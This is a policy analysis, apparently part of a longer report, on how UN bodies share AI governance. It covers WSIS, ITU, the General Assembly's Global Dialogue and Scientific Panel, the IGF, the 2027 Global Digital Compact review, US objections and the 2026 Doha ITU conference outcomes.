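Portugal objected that some passages gave parts of WSIS a more central role than states had agreed. A likely example is the statement that member states reaffirmed WSIS as "the primary global framework guiding digital cooperation". In Resolution 80/173, they had only called the action lines the main framework for carrying out WSIS's own vision.

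In July, ECOSOC's members responded to the practical criticism by asking UNGIS for an updated road map every year, with detailed timelines, clear responsibilities and measurable targets.

Separately, the facilitators must produce a road map for each action line by the CSTD's session in 2027, linking the line to the Sustainable Development Goals and to commitments in the Compact, with possible targets and indicators. Because the Compact includes commitments on AI, these road maps could give AI a more definite place in WSIS. UNESCO, for example, could add a target on AI ethics to the action line on ethics. But UNGIS expects the road maps in April, a few weeks before the Panel is due to present its next annual report. Unless the Panel publishes early, the facilitators will have to rely on its preliminary report and thematic briefs.

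### Which links bind

The General Assembly can instruct the UN Secretariat but not separate organisations such as ITU and UNESCO, which weakens almost every link between WSIS and the AI bodies.

The firmest commitments concern the Dialogue. In Resolution 79/325, the Assembly decided on the yearly meetings and the 2027 consultations, and it requested the Secretary-General to support both new bodies. The requests for road maps are a little weaker because the Assembly addressed them to groups made up largely of agencies it does not control, though it did set dates, and UNGIS met the first one. Paragraph 86 is weaker still, as the Working Group's partial response showed. The encouragement to agencies to consider the work of the Panel and the Dialogue is the weakest.

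Overlap remains likely in several places. Three groups now coordinate UN work that includes AI: UNGIS, the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, and the Working Group on Digital Technologies. The last of these follows up the Compact and has its own subgroup on AI, which ITU co-chairs. ITU also has a leading role in all three groups. Each group has made its own inventory. UNGIS matched the Compact to WSIS activities, the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI listed training programmes, and the Working Group on Digital Technologies linked UN projects to both the Compact and the action lines in its *GDC Implementation Map*.

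The waste may be smaller than this suggests, since the *GDC Implementation Map* builds on the UNGIS one. The number of meetings is a more serious problem for governments, as González Sanz warned. The CSTD made AI the priority theme of its April 2026 session (CSTD, 2026), less than three months before the Dialogue. During the WSIS+20 negotiations, the European University Institute's submission, *WSIS+20 Policy Brief Consultation*, warned that UN frameworks on AI were competing and proposed using the zero draft to reconcile them, but states instead asked the agencies to coordinate better.

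### The 2027 Compact review

The most direct link between WSIS and the AI bodies will be the General Assembly's high-level review of the Compact, during the session that opens in September 2027. States will base their discussion on a progress report from the Secretary-General. Under Resolution 80/173, they will also take input from the CSTD, the IGF and the action line facilitators. In the same resolution, states encouraged the meeting to consider how well WSIS and the Compact fit together. Under Resolution 79/325, the review will also receive the common understandings on AI governance that governments are supposed to agree on around the New York Dialogue.

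The two resolutions set up these contributions separately. The facilitators do not have to comment on the common understandings, and the Dialogue's Co-Chairs do not have to consult WSIS bodies. States may therefore receive two sets of advice on AI that nobody has tried to reconcile.

They may also decide the future of the new bodies. The final paragraph of Resolution 79/325 provides that the continuation of their terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" at the review. The word "may" makes this optional, and the resolution does not specify what happens if states don't take up the matter. The most natural reading is that the bodies would continue, because the Assembly set no end date for either and told the Dialogue to meet annually. A government that wanted to close them could argue that "continuation" implies a fresh decision.

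The calendar gives WSIS the more secure position:

- **April 2027:** the CSTD is due to receive the action line road maps.
- **3 and 4 May 2027:** the second Dialogue meets in New York.
- **From September 2027:** the General Assembly reviews the Compact and may decide on the future of the Panel and the Dialogue.
- **February 2029:** the terms of the first Panel members end.
- **2035:** the General Assembly holds its next overall review of WSIS.

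The first Panel members will still have more than a year left to serve when the Assembly session that includes the review opens. Ending the Panel then would cut their terms short, which gives states a practical reason to let them finish. If states keep the Panel, the Assembly will need to appoint the next 40 members by February 2029 to avoid a gap, about six years before its next full review of WSIS.

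## The dispute over the UN's main home for AI governance

When states designed the Dialogue in 2025, they avoided choosing one home for it by having it move between Geneva, where ITU and much of WSIS operate, and New York, where the General Assembly meets. The drafts of Resolution 79/325 show how they reached that compromise. The arguments since then have mostly been about which side should gain from it.

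### How the Dialogue came to alternate between two cities

Negotiators began with the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summed up the first consultations. Under it, the Dialogue would meet at least once a year beside existing UN conferences, "including in New York and Geneva", with a view to combining existing meetings. Negotiators then revised the draft resolution at least four times before the Assembly adopted it. From the second revision on, two parts of the text changed as follows:

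| Text | Where the Dialogue meets | What governments prepare for the 2027 Compact review |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision | Beside AI for Good in 2026 and a New York science forum in 2027, with no rule for later years | A chapter on AI governance within the review |
| Third revision, 24 June 2025 | The same two events "initially", and alternation between Geneva and New York | A separate resolution on AI governance |
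| Fourth revision | As in the third revision | A negotiated declaration that other stakeholders could endorse |
| Adopted text, 26 August 2025 | As in the third revision | Common understandings, reached through consultations |

The second revision of the UN General Assembly's draft resolution gave each city one meeting but guaranteed neither a later one. Negotiators added the alternation in the third revision, which Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* dates to 24 June, and inserted the word "initially" before the two named events. The cities therefore take turns for as long as the Dialogue lasts, but the host events are fixed only through 2027. Geneva can expect the Dialogue back in 2028, but ITU has no guarantee that the meeting will again take place alongside AI for Good.

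Over the same drafts, states became less ambitious about what the Dialogue should produce. The third revision would have led to a resolution on AI governance before the Compact review. The fourth revision changed this to a declaration, and the text the UN General Assembly adopted kept only consultations, so states settled the Dialogue's meeting place more firmly than its purpose.

How long the Dialogue will run is also open to interpretation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed expert discussion in July 2026 in which participants said the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session. That is consistent with the list of named events, but not with the decision to hold the Dialogue annually.

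### The case for ITU and Geneva

ITU's claim rests on work it already does. On 10 July 2025, a year before the first UN Dialogue, it held its own AI Governance Dialogue at AI for Good, together with 53 UN entities. The co-chairs came from the United Arab Emirates and France. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reports more than ten thousand attendees from around 170 countries, though that figure probably covers the whole AI for Good summit. The statement's ten points largely match the seven topics that governments were then negotiating in New York, but they also include AI's use of energy and water and the governance of computing power, which were not on that list.

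ITU did not present this event as a rival to the Assembly's Dialogue. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) describes the co-chairs' summary as possible "valuable input" for the 2026 meeting in Geneva.

The best argument for giving ITU a larger role is that its technical standards can change how companies build and test products, which a summary of a discussion may not do. ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies and universities, so governments and engineers already work together there. At AI for Good in 2026, one workshop built on an ITU standards group's work on AI benchmarks. That month, ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president and the head of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and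 Anthropic.

Others would give the role to WSIS as a whole. *AI for Human Dignity* (Barbosa, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the head of UN DESA, proposed making WSIS a global hub for AI governance, with five new action lines. The brief argued that WSIS's focus on development would help poorer countries participate meaningfully. States kept the old action lines instead.

Critics can reply that ITU's mandate on AI is narrow. Its main text on the subject is Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), whose title ties AI to telecommunications. Knowledge of networks is of limited help with questions about employment, elections or privacy. UNESCO and other WSIS agencies cover some of these questions, but then the main home for AI governance would be a group of agencies rather than ITU.

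Defenders of the present Internet also have an older distrust of ITU. Before the Doha conference, the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, opposed proposals to extend ITU's remit into Internet architecture and identifiers, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. It recalled the divisions over the Internet at an ITU treaty conference in 2012. AI is a different subject, but many of the same governments and organisations would be arguing about it. Politics also enters ITU's technical work. In its approach to Doha, the Council of the EU (2026) reaffirmed a common position on Russia and Belarus across ITU's processes.

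### The case for the General Assembly

Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Dialogue in Geneva by saying that it gives "every country a seat at the table". The reasoning, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), is that countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most existing rules, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Uruguay made a similar case for the G77 group of developing countries when the Assembly appointed the Panel, calling for comprehensive international frameworks that include them fairly.

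The case for the Assembly rests partly on its universal membership, which ITU shares, but its particular advantage is its broad remit. Its members can take up human rights, safety or the economy without first linking them to telecommunications. They have already agreed to seek common understandings on AI before the 2027 review.

Everyone can take part, but their priorities differ. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. In the expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract and doubted there was a way forward, given changes of leadership at the UN and tensions between the major powers.

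The New York track also depends on Geneva. The Dialogue's joint secretariat consists of ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's executive office, and ITU and UNESCO coordinated it for the first session. Governments that want the Assembly in charge therefore still need the agencies to do much of the work. So the contest between the two cities is partly over who sets the agenda, and less over who has the staff.

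### The IGF as an open alternative

Most people who build or test advanced AI systems work outside government. The IGF lets them discuss policy alongside officials, and because its mandate is permanent, it does not depend on the 2027 review. In their own map of the negotiations, Barbosa and colleagues grouped Japan, the United States and South Korea with companies, engineers and civil society in a coalition for the multistakeholder model. That does not show that these governments want the IGF to lead on AI.

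Barbosa and colleagues did not propose that either. They wanted the IGF to remain the central forum for the Internet and to exchange reports with the Dialogue on shared objectives. That role is probably more realistic. The IGF cannot negotiate an agreement among governments, and its openness is less distinctive now that companies and civil society can also attend the Dialogue. It would be a good place to find out early if a proposed rule is unworkable, but governments would have to agree on the rule elsewhere.

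### Several venues and no single home

A fourth position is that the UN does not need a main home for AI. Resolution 80/173 comes close to this in practice. As CADE describes, states assigned a task on finance to ITU and one on training to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, keeping both within existing structures. One participant in the July 2026 discussion compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's, coordinating existing institutions without creating new frameworks.

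Recent events support the view that AI will be handled in more than one forum. On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, addressed the UN Security Council about AI's rapid advance, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026). Military AI, a clear concern of the Council, is outside the remit of both the Panel and the Dialogue. UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI notified it of activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times, which Arete News calls a "rogue AI" incident.

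The drawback is that small delegations cannot cover overlapping meetings. In 2026 the Dialogue ran on 6 and 7 July, the WSIS Forum from 6 to 10 July and AI for Good from 7 to 10 July. Holding them in one city reduced travel costs, but a country with one delegate had to choose between the Dialogue and the WSIS Forum on both days. A coordinator could reduce such clashes, but could not make the agencies change their priorities.

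### The American objection and the vote on the Panel

The United States objects to any central UN role in AI governance. It let the UN General Assembly adopt Resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025, but six months later it asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members and called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

The vote was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the Panel itself but was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. Digital Watch gives no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia, so the only objection of principle it reports is the American one. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. Some may have been absent, so their not voting is not evidence for either side.

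The American argument about the mandate is weak, because the Panel only assesses evidence. The argument about competence is more serious, because the UN does not build advanced AI systems and most of the computing power behind them is in the United States. Rules that the American government rejects would do little to constrain many of the leading developers.

Spain, which had helped lead negotiations on the resolution, answered that AI makes states interdependent in ways that none can govern alone. This is a good reason for countries to talk, including the United States, whose companies sell their products abroad, but it does not show that the UN is the right place to set rules. The UK was more cautious, saying that the Panel's legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence and scientific rigour.

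The United States has not boycotted the process. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to the Geneva Dialogue, where she spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

### What ITU's members decided in Doha

The same objection reached ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The conference meets every four years and can make treaties. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) included an addendum on Resolution 214, posted two weeks before the opening.

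*Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, a CircleID article by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, describes a United States proposal to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in Resolution 214, delete references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. The change of term alone would probably have excluded much of the AI now used in telecommunications networks. Yet the United States, with Canada, had been among the countries that proposed the resolution in 2022. Rutkowski describes the five other proposals as modest. They came from African, European and Arab regional groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Viet Nam together.

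Arete News reports that governments agreed to expand ITU's work on AI. The list of outcomes in Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, is more specific:

- promoting the secure and interoperable use of AI
- supporting international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient ICTs
- helping developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI

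Everything on the list fits ITU's existing technical and development work. The list includes no general mandate to govern AI and nothing about ITU's role in WSIS.

The outcome of the American proposal is still unclear. ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions, on 27 November, but CircleID reports that only authorised ITU users can open them. The public therefore cannot yet check the revised wording of Resolution 214 or of any resolution on WSIS. The published list omits governance and ethics, which could mean that the United States succeeded, or equally that the resolution was always mainly about telecommunications. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts "Standards and Policy" among the three pillars of its AI activities, so a ban on governance work could end some of what ITU does now, even while its technical work grows.

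### Venues outside the UN

Governments also have alternatives to the UN, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are building their own. The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met AI executives in France in June 2026. Later that month the United States held a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, which now has 24 signatories. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined it, and several feared that the two initiatives would deepen the division between the powers. China still works through the UN as well. It backed the Panel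 and urged it to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Smaller states can also take part in more than one of these efforts. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the UN Dialogue.

### How the options compare

The options differ less in who may attend than in what governments can do once they are there.

| Option | Who may take part | Expertise | Can governments negotiate there? | Who pays | Which countries can staff it |
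|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU and WSIS | All states; companies and others as ITU members or at open events | Strong on networks and standards; other agencies cover ethics and development | Yes in ITU, mainly on telecommunications; the WSIS Forum only discusses | ITU's members; no separate budget for the action lines | Those with telecommunications specialists, which most have |
| General Assembly track | All states; others can join the Dialogue | The Panel, with staff from UN agencies | Yes, on any civilian use of AI | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | Most have diplomats in New York, but few have AI specialists there |
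| IGF | Anyone with an interest | Strong on the Internet, and varied on AI | No | Largely voluntary contributions, with host countries paying for much of the annual meeting | Officials from small states compete for travel money with other meetings |
| Several venues | Depends on the venue | The widest range | Only in some venues | Each agency, plus the cost of coordination | Mainly larger and richer states |
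| No central UN role | Countries that the organisers invite | National agencies and companies | Yes, among those taking part | The governments involved | Mainly states with AI industries or powerful partners |

Attendance at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha is a rough test of ITU's entry in the last column. The conference drew 179 of ITU's 194 member states for almost three weeks, and 158 of them signed the Final Acts. ITU can evidently get governments to send people, but states also elect its leaders at the conference and decide on matters such as radio spectrum, so they have strong reasons to attend that are unrelated to AI.

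Attendance is also a poor measure of who can follow a negotiation in detail. A telecommunications regulator may know the standards but lack authority over human rights or employment. A diplomat in New York can negotiate on all of these but may need technical advice from home. Poorer countries are short of both kinds of staff. In Resolution 79/325, states encouraged donors to pay for travel to the Dialogue, but this support is voluntary and does not cover specialists to prepare a country's position between meetings.
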